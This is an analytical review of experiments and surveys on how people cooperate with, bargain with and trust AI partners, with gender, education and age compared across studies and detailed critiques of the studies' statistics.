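The article reports very small p-values for several of these comparisons. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to show what chance alone would produce. Bazazi and colleagues shuffled the participants' choices and predictions, which removed any link between the two but kept the totals the same. They did this 100 times and compared the shuffled data with the real data.

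Suppose a group cooperates in 50 rounds out of 100 and predicts cooperation in 60. If choices had nothing to do with predictions, about 30 rounds would combine cooperation with a prediction of cooperation. If the real number is 45, people evidently cooperate more when they expect cooperation in return. Comparing the real data with shuffled data tests only for that link. Women and men could behave identically and still both differ greatly from the shuffled data, so a p-value below 0.001 from this test is not evidence that women differ from men, or that people treat AI differently from humans.

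The p-values are also too small for the question they do address. Bazazi and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the gap between the real data and the simulated average with the uncertainty in that average. Running more simulations reduces this uncertainty, so almost any gap becomes "significant" with enough of them. With 100 shuffles, the t-value is ten times the distance between the real count and the simulated average, measured in standard deviations of the shuffled counts.

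For the comparison of human and AI partners, the t-values exceeded 57.9, so the real counts were at least 5.8 standard deviations from the average across random shuffles, which is strong evidence of a link. But for the partner's gender, the smallest t-value was about 3.3 (p < 0.0014). That count was a third of a standard deviation from the average, and about three quarters of random shuffles would land at least as far away. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the correct way to calculate such p-values is to count the shuffles at least as extreme as the real data and include the real data in the count. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

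### Gender and cooperation between humans

Research on cooperation between people gives little reason to expect a large difference between women and men. *Sex differences in cooperation* (2011), a meta-analysis of 272 results from 50 years of research on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, found that women cooperated more by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly 2.5 percentage points when about half of all players cooperate. This difference was not statistically significant. A later review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, cites a second meta-analysis that also found no significant difference, and concludes that the effect of gender depends heavily on the setting.

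A small gender difference may still exist in online games like the British one. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) combined 31 studies of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas by Capraro's group, covering 7,322 Americans. Women cooperated 49.7% of the time and men 45.2%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. In individual studies, women cooperated anywhere from 18 points less than men to 22 points more. The 7-point gap in the British experiment is well within that range, and because it also appears with human partners, it needs no explanation involving AI.

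The effect of the partner's gender fits less well with the meta-analysis, which found that men cooperated with men more than women did with women, and that women cooperated more than men in mixed pairs. In the British experiment, women cooperated with female humans more than men did with male humans (69% against 40%), and men cooperated more than women in mixed pairs (54% against 38%). One likely reason for the difference is that players in most earlier studies did not know their partner's gender. Bazazi and colleagues cite the few studies in which players did know, and in those both sexes cooperated more with women.

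*Large losses from little lies* notes that people also tended to expect more cooperation from women in earlier Prisoner's Dilemmas. Bazazi and colleagues think this expectation is justified, because women did cooperate more. But their participants expected 73% of partners labelled female to cooperate and 40% of those labelled male, a gap of 33 points, while the actual difference between women and men in the experiment was 7 points. The yes-or-no format of the predictions probably exaggerates the gap, since someone who puts the chance of cooperation slightly above 50% for women and slightly below 50% for men will predict "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man.

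## Thirty frequent LLM users and the effect of the partner's label

The British experiment used one-shot games, and nothing suggested that its bots were LLMs. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 15 men and 15 women play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against partners described as a "human", a "rule-based AI" and an "LLM", with 50 rounds against each. All three partners were actually GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024.

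### One model behind three labels

Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator none. Participants met the three partners in random order, knew that each game would last 50 rounds and received cash in proportion to their total score. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules, told it to maximise its own score and passed on the participant's choice after each round.

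Each label came with a description. Participants read that experts had programmed the rule-based AI to behave predictably, and that the LLM was a ChatGPT model that nobody had trained for this game. The first description suggests that a player could find a pattern by trying things out, so participants may have reacted to that hint as well as to the kind of partner.

The partner's behaviour could also differ between labels, because GPT-4 Turbo responded to each participant's moves. If a participant defected a few times early on to test the partner labelled as a rule-based AI, the model may have defected in return, and both would then have cooperated less. The label would still have caused the drop, but a cooperation rate over 50 rounds reflects how the two players responded to each other as well as the participant's attitude.

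Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the "human", 47.5% with the "rule-based AI" and 47.7% with the "LLM". The machine penalty for the LLM was therefore 6.3 percentage points (p = 0.029), close to the 7 points that Dvorak and colleagues found for ChatGPT in a far larger sample.

The penalty might have been larger with real human partners. The March 2025 version of Jiang and colleagues' preprint, which they revised in May, includes a fourth game in which participants played each other. The median participant cooperated 71% of the time in that game, compared with 58% against the supposed human. Some pairs cooperated in all 50 rounds. But real people played differently from GPT-4 Turbo, so this gap reflects both the partner's behaviour and any doubts participants had about whether the "human" was real.

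### Women, men and the three labels

Overall, men cooperated about 51% of the time on average and women 49%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.65). The margin of error on the difference is roughly 8 points, so the study is too small to show that the sexes cooperate equally.

The interaction between gender and label was significant (F = 8.63, p < 0.001). F compares the variation the interaction explains with the unexplained variation, and a value this high would rarely arise by chance. The cell means below are calculated from the averages and differences that Jiang and colleagues report in the March version.

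| Partner's label | Women cooperated | Men cooperated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 49.6% | 58.4% | Men 9 points higher |
| Rule-based AI | 52.6% | 42.4% | Women 10 points higher |
| LLM | 44.2% | 51.0% | Men 7 points higher |

Almost all of the interaction between gender and label comes from the rule-based AI. Men cooperated with it 16 points less than with the "human", while women cooperated with it 3 points more, a difference of 19 points. With the LLM, men cooperated 7.3 points less than with the "human" and women 5.4 points less. The difference between these drops is about 2 points, with a standard error of about 5, so the data are consistent with a drop anywhere from 8 points smaller among men to 12 points larger. The significant interaction across three labels is therefore not evidence that women and men differ in how they treat an LLM compared with a human.

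Jiang and colleagues say they do not know why men cooperated more with the LLM than with the rule-based AI, while women did the reverse. Men may have been quicker to test the supposedly predictable partner, but the published results do not show whether they were. The gap between women and men facing the rule-based AI is also less certain than the interaction, because its p-value of 0.04 would rise to about 0.12 if corrected for comparing the sexes under three labels.

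In the British experiment, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, women cooperated with AI more than men did. In the study discussed here, women also cooperated more than men with the rule-based AI, but less than men with the LLM.

### An error in the women's figure for the LLM

The May version instead gives a mean of 42.4% and a standard deviation of 13.94 points for women playing the LLM, exactly the same as for men playing the rule-based AI. Given the other results, this is probably a copying error, although two groups of 15 people could match that closely by chance.

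Women's cooperation rate with the LLM works out to about 44.4%. The study had equal numbers of women and men, so the overall rate of 47.7% is the average of the two groups' rates, and men cooperated 51.0% of the time (2 × 47.7 − 51.0 = 44.4). The March version implies a rate of 44.2%, since it reports that women cooperated 8.4 points less with the LLM than with the rule-based AI. It also lists a standard deviation of 14.79 for women facing the LLM.

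Correcting the error shrinks the cooperation gap between men and women facing the LLM from 8.6 points to about 7. Neither gap is statistically significant. The corrected gap has a p-value of about 0.18 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from men cooperating 3 points less than women to 17 points more.

A study of this size could detect only very large gaps between women and men. Participants' cooperation rates varied with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the standard error of a difference between two groups of 15 is 13 × √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 4.7 points. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, a true gap has to be nearly three times its standard error, or about 14 points. Detecting a 7-point gap equally reliably would take roughly 55 women and 55 men. The 150 rounds each person played make that person's own rate more precise, but the comparison still includes only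 15 women and 15 men.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that designers could adapt an AI agent's tone, assertiveness or responsiveness to the user's gender. Their results offer little support for this, because the gender gap towards the LLM could easily be due to chance and the experiment did not vary any of those features.

### What decision times can show

Men took longer than women to complete a set of 50 rounds (p < 0.001). Both sexes took longest with the "human", less time with the LLM and least with the rule-based AI. Jiang and colleagues conclude that men spent more time analysing their strategy.

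Longer decision times can have other causes. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2018), which examines repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, explains that speed also depends on how fast people take in information and how carefully they avoid mistakes. A person may decide quickly because the choice feels instinctive, or because she has already worked out what to do. The March version calls the measure both "contemplation time" and "completion time". Since researchers had to pass each choice on to the model, the recorded times may include some waiting.

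Slow decisions also do not reliably indicate whether someone is willing to cooperate. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) cites two studies in which people who generally care about others' interests cooperated more when they took longer to decide. Among more selfish people, one study found no link and the other found that slower decisions went with less cooperation.

Both sexes decided fastest with the rule-based AI, but women cooperated with it more than with any other partner and men cooperated with it least, so fast decisions can accompany either high or low cooperation. The decision times are reasonable evidence that the labels changed how people approached the game, but they do not show whether women or men trusted the LLM more.

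### Anger at an LLM's defection

Jiang and colleagues interviewed participants for 15 minutes after each game, asking about their strategy and how they felt when the partner defected. Many participants treated the rule-based AI as a puzzle. They defected early to see how it would react, and felt little when it defected. "I don't feel anything; it's just the fixed choices of code," one said. They were more forgiving towards the supposed human. One participant attributed the partner's defection to the complexity of human nature, and another would have given the partner a second chance after a single betrayal.

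Participants thought of the LLM as a partner that was watching and learning from them. One avoided defecting because the LLM might conclude that the participant "tends to betray", which would make cooperation hard to restore. Another cooperated a little more to leave a good impression. Some took it personally when the LLM defected. A man whose partner defected in the final round said, "It is very clever, but I am very angry," and pointed out that he could have done the same but chose not to.

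The final round works like a one-shot game, so a player who cares only about points should defect in it, and the researchers had told the model to maximise its score. Participants' cooperation also fell sharply after about round 40, so many of them evidently understood this logic. The angry player complained that the LLM had broken an understanding between them, holding it to a standard people usually apply to other people.

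The questionnaire results agree with the interviews. Of the 30 participants, 25 condemned betrayal by the LLM more strongly than betrayal by the rule-based AI, and 26 said they rewarded or punished the LLM more often. In a later talk, *AI as a Social Actor*, Jiang (2026) added that 60% considered rule-based AI more reliable, though a split of 18 to 12 could easily arise by chance. The questions compared the LLM only with the rule-based AI, so they do not show whether participants judged the LLM more harshly than they would a person.

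Participants who condemned the LLM more said that its natural language made betrayal seem deliberate, its complexity made them suspicious, and its abilities had raised their expectations. But the game consisted only of choices to cooperate or defect, so participants saw no language from the LLM while playing. They were probably drawing on their experience with ChatGPT and similar tools outside the experiment. People who had never used an LLM might have reacted differently to the same label.

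Despite these feelings, overall cooperation did not differ between the two AI partners (p = 0.96). The average may hide changes during the game, since participants cooperated more with the LLM than with the rule-based AI in the first 15 rounds. According to Jiang, cooperation with the LLM then dropped more sharply after a betrayal. This is consistent with high expectations followed by disappointment, but the interviews may also have contributed, because spending 15 minutes discussing how betrayal felt could change how someone approaches the next partner.

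The researchers' measure of forgiveness is hard to interpret. After cooperation broke down, they counted how often the partner cooperated before both players did so again. The median was 42% for the "human" and 35% for the LLM (p = 0.008), and Jiang and colleagues take the higher figure to mean that participants more readily accepted a human's attempts to restore cooperation. It could equally mean the opposite, because a participant who ignores several cooperative moves in a row raises the figure. In the March version, the figure for real human partners was only 38%, even though participants cooperated with them most. The interviews are therefore better evidence that people resented an LLM's defection, although this evidence comes from only a few quoted participants. Most quotations do not identify the speaker's gender, so they do not explain why women and men responded differently to the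 labels.

### Why the study cannot test age or familiarity

All 30 participants were between 18 and 29, with an average age of 23.7, so comparing ages within this group cannot show how people in their sixties treat an LLM. The published participant table does not list education.

The sample is just as narrow in its experience with LLMs. Jiang and colleagues recruited only people who had used LLM tools, mostly ChatGPT and coding assistants, so the study cannot show what first-time use changes. Of the 30 participants, 23 (76.7%) used such tools almost every day, six used them weekly and one monthly. So little variation (range restriction) would make any link between frequency of use and cooperation hard to see.

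Differences in how often women and men used LLMs probably do not explain their different responses to the labels, since 12 of the 15 men and 11 of the 15 women were daily users. The two groups may still have differed in what they used the tools for or how well they understood them, which the table does not record.

Frequent use does not seem to eliminate the machine penalty, since these participants still cooperated less with the "LLM" than with the "human". Testing whether frequent use reduces the penalty would require people who rarely or never use LLMs to play the same games.

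## Education, reasoning skill and play against LLM opponents

People with more education may treat an LLM differently because of the schooling itself, or because many of them also reason better about games, earn more or use AI more at work. Their field of study may matter too. In the 2019 trust game, people with technology or engineering degrees sent more money to robots and AI. A survey that asks only for someone's highest qualification cannot separate these explanations.

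In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) looked at reasoning skill on its own. They had students play a guessing game against each other and against LLMs, and tested how well each student understood the game.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If Ana expects the others to choose at random, she expects an average of about 50 and names 33. If she expects the others to have worked that out, she names 22, two thirds of 33. Another step of this reasoning gives 15, and repeating it indefinitely leads to 0. If everyone names 0, nobody can do better by switching, so game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Most people stop after one or two steps, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than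 Humans* (2025).

With three players, 0 is a good choice only if the others also choose low numbers. Suppose Ana names 0 and her opponents name 20 and 30. The average is 16.7 and the target, two-thirds of the average, is 11.1, so the player who named 20 wins. With two players, 0 can never lose. If Ana names 0 and Ben names 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, so Ana wins. The two-player game therefore tests whether a player can find the best answer, while success in the three-player game also depends on what she expects of her opponents.

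### Lower numbers against LLMs

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited 72 students at the University of Edinburgh, 54 of them women, with an average age of 22.6. They looked for students in quantitative subjects but avoided the economics department, where many would have known the game. The students first played several versions of the game against each other, then predicted how the others had chosen, and then played the three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude. The winner of a game received £3, split equally if there was a tie. Students learned the results only at the end and earned about £17 on average, including £5 for turning up.

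| Three-player game | Against students | Against LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average without the zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Each student played both kinds of opponent, so the researchers could compare the same student's choices against each. The average number chosen was 6 points lower against the LLMs (p = 0.004), and the number of students choosing 0 rose from 3 to 11 (p = 0.024). Half the students chose a lower number against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, while 38% chose a higher one, by 7 points. The extra zeros account for slightly less than half of the fall in the average, since a gap of 3.3 points remains without the zeros, although Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute most of the fall to them.

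The order of the games may explain part of the result. Every student played against people first and so had more practice by the time they faced the LLMs. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which players chose lower numbers from round to round without feedback. In three of the four Edinburgh sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the three-player game against people. Among these 54 students, the average choice was only 4.1 points lower against the LLMs, which could be chance (p = 0.15), and the share choosing zero rose from 5.6% to 16.7% (p = 0.066). In the remaining session, the game against people came first, and the published averages imply a drop of roughly 12 points, as one would expect if practice mattered. However, that session had only 18 students.

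The two games also differed in more than the opponent. The researchers paid for two randomly chosen games from the first part but always paid for the game against the LLMs, so students had more reason to think hard about it. The instructions also used the word "advanced" twice for the LLMs and nothing comparable for the students. The researchers could have removed these problems by having half the participants face the LLMs first, paying equally for both games and using neutral wording.

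The students who expected LLMs to reason their way to 0 were wrong about ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2, which both chose 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes had them play the game beforehand. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so a student who named 29 won the same £3 as one who named 0. Later models came closer to what these students expected. In tests by Alekseenko and colleagues, most of the 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose lower numbers than people typically do, but none reliably found the best answer in the two-player game.

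### How much of the change came from skilled players

To count as highly skilled, a student had to do three things:

- choose 0 in at least one of two two-player games;
- name the winning number after learning what eight computerised opponents had chosen;
- choose a number in a two-player game that fitted her own predictions about the other students. Someone who predicted a lowest choice of 10, for example, should not have named 20.

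Sixteen students chose 0 at least once, 59 found the winning number, and 17 acted in line with their predictions. Twelve students (17%) did all three.

In their summary, Barak and Costa-Gomes write that highly skilled students were mainly responsible for the shift towards lower numbers. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, partly because their counts disagree. They report that 36% of the students who chose 0 against the LLMs were skilled, which is 4 of 11. On that count, most of the zeros came from students who were not skilled, and 33% of the skilled students chose 0, compared with 12% of the others, a difference that could arise by chance (p of about 0.08). But when they describe the students' reasons, they mention six skilled students who chose 0. If six is correct, the shares are 50% and 8%, and a difference that large is unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.002).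 Their own test gives p = 0.066, but it counts 17 students as skilled instead of 12.

Even the higher count would not show that skilled students changed their choices more. We would also need to know how often they chose 0 against people in the same three-player game, and Barak and Costa-Gomes report this only for the whole sample. Their definition of skill also favours the result, because students had to choose 0 at least once to qualify. A student who chose 0 against both students and LLMs could still qualify, and would then add to the zeros against LLMs without having adjusted to the opponent.

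Research on games between people makes the claim more plausible. Alekseenko and colleagues review studies in which people with higher scores on cognitive tests chose lower numbers and responded more to their opponents' ability. In one of those studies, people below a certain level of ability did not respond to it at all. This makes sense, because knowing that an opponent can follow the reasoning to its end doesn't help a player who can't do so herself. Skilled players probably adjust more to an LLM, but the Edinburgh experiment is too small and its counts too inconsistent to estimate how much more.

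### What players expected of the LLMs

After the game, the researchers asked students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who chose 0, six said the LLMs could reason their way to 0, for example because the models had seen similar problems before. Four others expected the LLMs to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Three of those four were in the skilled group, so the expectation of cooperation did not come only from students who had misunderstood the game.

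These answers are the only direct evidence of what students thought the LLMs would do. The researchers paid students for accurate predictions about each other but did not ask for predictions about the LLMs. They also describe the reasons only of students who chose 0, not of the 38% who raised their number. Some of that 38% may have expected an LLM to choose at random or reason badly.

Sharing the prize in the guessing game also differs from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gives up the chance of a higher payoff so that both can earn more. Players in the guessing game can't increase their joint earnings. If all three name 0, they get £1 each, and the total is still £3. A low number indicates that a player expects low numbers from others, but it can't be used to measure her goodwill towards them.

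It is therefore hard to predict how the skilled students would have treated an LLM in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who expected flawless reasoning should have expected it to defect, since defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, and would probably have defected too. Those who expected it to cooperate could have cooperated too or taken advantage of it. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-ability players cooperated less after learning that their partner had low ability. Skill can thus change cooperation through what a player believes about the partner, although the partners in that experiment were people, not LLMs.

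### Schooling and field of study

The Edinburgh students varied widely in reasoning skill even though all were at university. Long schooling does not guarantee strong reasoning. In a two-player guessing game that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, only 37% of the audience at economics and psychology conferences and 10% of undergraduates chose 0.

Schooling and reasoning skill are correlated partly because able children stay in education longer. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data on people born in Britain in 1970, who took an intelligence test at age 10 and a numeracy test at 34. Earlier studies had estimated that each year of higher education adds about one IQ point. After correcting for measurement error in the tests, Eriksson and colleagues put the gain at 0.4 points per year. A three-year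 degree would then add little more than one point, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. If graduates play differently against an LLM because they reason better, most of their reasoning advantage probably predates their degree.

Kozak and Fel (2024), in *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, found that students further into their studies reported more trust in AI. They surveyed 1,088 students in Poland and 1,010 in the United Kingdom in late 2023 and early 2024. Students rated six uses of AI from 1 to 5, including medical services without human doctors, financial transactions, legal services and childcare. Each student's score is the sum of the ratings, between 6 and 30.

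| Students | Average trust score |
|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 12.3 |
| Year 4 and above | 14.8 |
| Women | 11.7 |
| Men | 14.8 |
| Studying in Poland | 11.6 |
| Studying in the United Kingdom | 14.0 |

Later-year students scored 2.5 points higher than earlier-year students. The gap shrank to 1.8 points after Kozak and Fel adjusted for gender, nationality, country of study and religion, but it was still very unlikely to be due to chance. Later-year students averaged only about 2.5 per question, below the midpoint of 3, so they were less reluctant than earlier-year students but not enthusiastic.

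Kozak and Fel suggest that knowledge gained at university makes students more open to AI. Their data cannot show this, because they surveyed different students in different years of study, not the same students over time. Later-year students are also older, and some of those who started with them have dropped out or left after a first degree. The researchers did not adjust for age or for how often students used AI, and either could explain the difference between years. The survey questions were about handing particular jobs to AI, and someone may consider an AI system reliable but still want a human to look after her children.

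Kozak and Fel compared years of study but not subjects. Fel, Kozak and Tadeja (2026) compared subjects in *The impact of artificial intelligence in religious and sociocultural contexts*, a later article with the same number of students from each country, but they measured how much students think AI influences their lives. Students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics reported the most influence in the United Kingdom, while students of health and medicine did in Poland. A medical student may expect AI to transform her work and dread it, so we cannot tell from these answers which students trust AI more. The difference between the countries suggests that field of study has no fixed effect on how people see AI.

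Income is harder to study among students, and it complicates comparisons between graduates and non-graduates. A well-paid graduate may cooperate in a game because a few pounds matter little to her. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, 47% of participants had a degree. People's choices lowered earnings when ChatGPT took over, and the drop was about the same after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic characteristics. The mix of participants is therefore unlikely to have created the average effect, but the adjustment does not show whether graduates and non-graduates reacted differently.

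### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

A more recent experiment, Fu, Hanaki and Wang's (2026) *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, recorded participants' level of study, subject and use of ChatGPT in a game where generosity costs money. At the University of Osaka, 78 people divided 100 points, worth 40 yen each, in ten rounds of bargaining. One player made an offer, and the other could accept it or reject it and make a counteroffer. If they agreed on the counteroffer, the first player kept only 60% of her share and the second only 40%. A third and final offer cut the shares again.

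A third of the participants bargained with each other and a third with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but knew that their own payment might depend on what an AI agent earned, which implied that the AI's points could go to a person. Participants offered other people 41.7 points on average and the AI 38.2. They accepted 85% of offers below 50 from people and 86% from the AI, but 98% when the AI's earnings could benefit a person.

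Fu and colleagues did not measure reasoning skill, but everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing. Graduate students offered about 2 points more than undergraduates, and engineering students offered about 2 points less than others, but both differences could easily be due to chance. More frequent ChatGPT users offered slightly less, but this could also be due to chance. Some of these differences are statistically significant in the last five rounds alone. However, the table lists identical standard errors for the early and late rounds, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

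Participants who used ChatGPT more often also accepted more offers (p ≈ 0.005). But this estimate combines offers from people and from the AI, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether the link differed between the two. Frequent users may have been more willing to accept offers from either.

People who use ChatGPT often may also have understood the game better. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. A participant who rejected it could earn at most 40 points in the next stage, and only if she kept all 100 for herself and the AI accepted nothing. Accepting was the best choice for anyone who cared only about money. If frequent users work this out more quickly, their higher acceptance rate reflects calculation rather than trust in the AI, and distinguishing the two would require a separate test of reasoning skill.

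## Age, gender and education in national and international surveys

Most of the experiments described so far recruited students or online workers in one or two countries. Opinion surveys reach many more people, including some who would never sign up for an economic game. They measure how much people say they trust and use AI, but not whether they cooperate with it, because respondents give up nothing by answering.

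### Trust and use in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The accounting firm KPMG helped fund the research, which was led by a team at the University of Melbourne. About 1,000 people took part in each country, and most of the samples matched the national population in age, gender and region.

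Respondents rated their willingness to trust AI on a seven-point scale. They were randomly assigned a question about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI that helps managers hire and promote people, or AI in general, so only about a quarter were asked about systems like ChatGPT. Overall, 46% were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The share willing to trust it was highest for healthcare AI, at 52%, and was 44% for generative AI. The figures below combine all four versions of the question.

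| Group | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 51% | 84% |
| Aged 35–54 | 48% | 69% |
| Aged 55 and over | 38% | 44% |
| University education | 52% | 74% |
| No university education | 39% | 57% |
| High income | 69% | 88% |
| Middle income | 45% | 66% |
| Low income | 32% | 47% |

Under-35s are 13 points ahead of the oldest group in trust but 40 points ahead in use. They differ from the middle group by only 3 points in trust but by 15 in use. Work explains some of the gap in use, since only 37% of people who were neither working nor studying used AI regularly. Retired people, for example, may have no objection to AI but no work tasks to use it for.

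The gaps by age and education also partly reflect where respondents live. In countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, such as India and Nigeria, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Respondents in emerging economies were younger and more likely to have degrees. In Nigeria, where respondents' average age was 38, 79% were willing to trust AI, compared with 28% in Japan, where the average age was 53.

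A rough calculation from the published country figures suggests that differences between countries could account for more than a third of the 13-point gaps in trust by age and education. If every respondent had the average trust of their own country, people under 35 would still average about 5 points higher than those aged 55 and over, and graduates about 5 points higher than non-graduates. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after adjusting for age and education, but they report the age and education gaps only for all countries together.

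In eight countries, the researchers could not recruit enough people over 65. In Slovenia, for example, this group made up 11% of the sample when it should have made up 27%. Older people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't, so the real age gap within those countries may be larger than the survey shows. The education figures are also less reliable in some countries. In India, 87% of respondents had a university education, which leaves few people without one to compare them with.

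Trust in AI varies more with income than with age or education, and income is correlated with both. Trust also varies with training. Of people with some training in AI, 60% were willing to trust it, compared with 37% of those without. Half of graduates had such training, compared with 27% of non-graduates, so training may explain part of the difference in trust between the two groups.

Gillespie and colleagues also modeled the factors associated with trust in AI. Confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate AI had by far the strongest link (a coefficient of 0.62, where 0 means no link). Worry about risks had a much weaker link (−0.08), and the coefficients for education and for living in an emerging economy were at most 0.03. People in this survey who say they are willing to trust AI may therefore largely mean that they expect governments and companies to keep it safe, which is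 a different matter from deciding how to treat an AI partner in a game.

### What "no gender difference" leaves open

Gillespie and colleagues write that men and women did not differ on any key measure, including trust and use. With 48,340 respondents, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so they sensibly reported only differences that explained at least 3% of the variation in people's answers. But differences below that threshold can be larger than one might expect.

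If two groups of equal size differ by d standard deviations, the difference explains d²/(d² + 4) of the variation. A difference that explains 3% of the variation is therefore about 0.35 standard deviations. If overall trust is 46% and answers follow a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean, for example, that 53% of men and 39% of women were willing to trust AI. A gender gap of 13 or 14 points, as large as the education gap, could therefore fall just below the 3% threshold. The real gap may well be close to zero, but the published result does not show that it is.

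A smaller survey did find a gap between men and women. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes three polls that the American research organisation ran in 2025, each with between 1,090 and 1,245 adults representative of the US population. In the November poll, 54% of men had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, compared with 46% of women. With a gap of 8 points, gender explains only about 1% of the variation in trust, so this result is compatible with the larger survey's.

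Although women state lower trust in AI in surveys, women in the British Prisoner's Dilemmas described earlier cooperated with AI more often than men did.

### People who use AI without trusting it

In the same November poll, 62% of Americans used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, and 21% used it daily. Only 5% had a lot of trust in its information, while 45% had some, 31% not much and 19% none. The share with at least some trust rose with use, from 20% of people who never used AI to 56% of occasional users, 73% of weekly users and 80% of daily users. Together, these figures imply that about a third of users had little or no trust in the information AI gave them.

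People may have good reasons to use AI they don't fully trust. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipe ideas, or for a first draft that she will check, without believing everything it produces. Using AI therefore isn't the same as trusting it, and the link between the two doesn't show which comes first. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it.

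Differences in use could account for some of the differences in trust, and the poll provides enough data to estimate how much. Among people who used AI, 68% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 20% of people who never used it. If trust depended only on use, women, 58% of whom used AI, would have a trust rate of 0.58 × 68 + 0.42 × 20, or about 48%. The table compares the predicted and actual rates for each group.

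| Group | Use AI personally | Trust predicted from use | Actual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| Women | 58% | 48% | 46% |
| High school or less | 50% | 44% | 41% |
| Some college | 60% | 49% | 48% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 78% | 57% | 61% |
| Aged 18–29 | 73% | 55% | 55% |
| Aged 30–44 | 65% | 51% | 42% |
| Aged 45–59 | 66% | 52% | 55% |
| Aged 60 and over | 50% | 44% | 50% |

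Differences in use predict about half of the gender gap in trust (4 of 8 points) and two thirds of the gap between the most and least educated (13 of 20 points). They predict age differences poorly. People over 60 used AI least but trusted it more than predicted, while people aged 30 to 44 trusted it much less than predicted. Each age group probably contained only 200 to 300 people, which gives a margin of error of at least 6 points, so the low figure for the 30–44 group needs to be replicated. Still, the American poll shows no sign of the steady decline in trust with age that the 47-country survey found.

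Trusting AI's information is also different from approving of AI. Although graduates trusted the information far more than people with a high school education or less, the two groups were about equally likely to say AI would make American society worse over the next 20 years (54% and 52%). Among daily users, 31% expected this.

Polls outside the United States show the same mixture of feelings. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports a 2025 poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the research company Ipsos. 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products and services make them nervous. The two figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% agreed with both. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on the 2026 round of the same poll in 32 countries,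 people in four English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain) were more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere.

### The gender gap in use

NORC asked about use in all three of its 2025 polls, so it can compare women and men over time.

| Use at least occasionally | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal life, men | 55% | 63% | 67% |
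| Personal life, women | 43% | 56% | 58% |
| *Gap* | *12 points* | *7 points* | *9 points* |
| Workplace, men | 48% | 54% | 61% |
| Workplace, women | 34% | 46% | 49% |
| *Gap* | *14 points* | *8 points* | *12 points* |

The polls are too imprecise to support NORC's conclusion that the gender gap narrowed over the year. The gap in personal use shrank by 3 percentage points between April and November, but each poll's estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 3 points. The standard error of the change is therefore about 4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a narrowing of 11 points to a widening of 5. The gap in use at work fell by 2 points, which is even easier to attribute to chance. NORC also notes that women's adoption slowed in the autumn.

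Women's use grew by 15 points in both settings, while men's grew by 12 and 13 points. A gap can also look smaller as a technology becomes common, because use cannot rise above 100% and the group that started first runs out of new users. The polls also count occasional and hourly users the same, so women and men could become equally likely to use AI and still differ in how much they use it.

### Rising use and falling trust

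Gillespie's team surveyed 17 of the 47 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and repeated some questions word for word in 2024. Each round used a new sample, so the results show changes in countries rather than in individuals.

| Average of 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% | 43% |
| See AI as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
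| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

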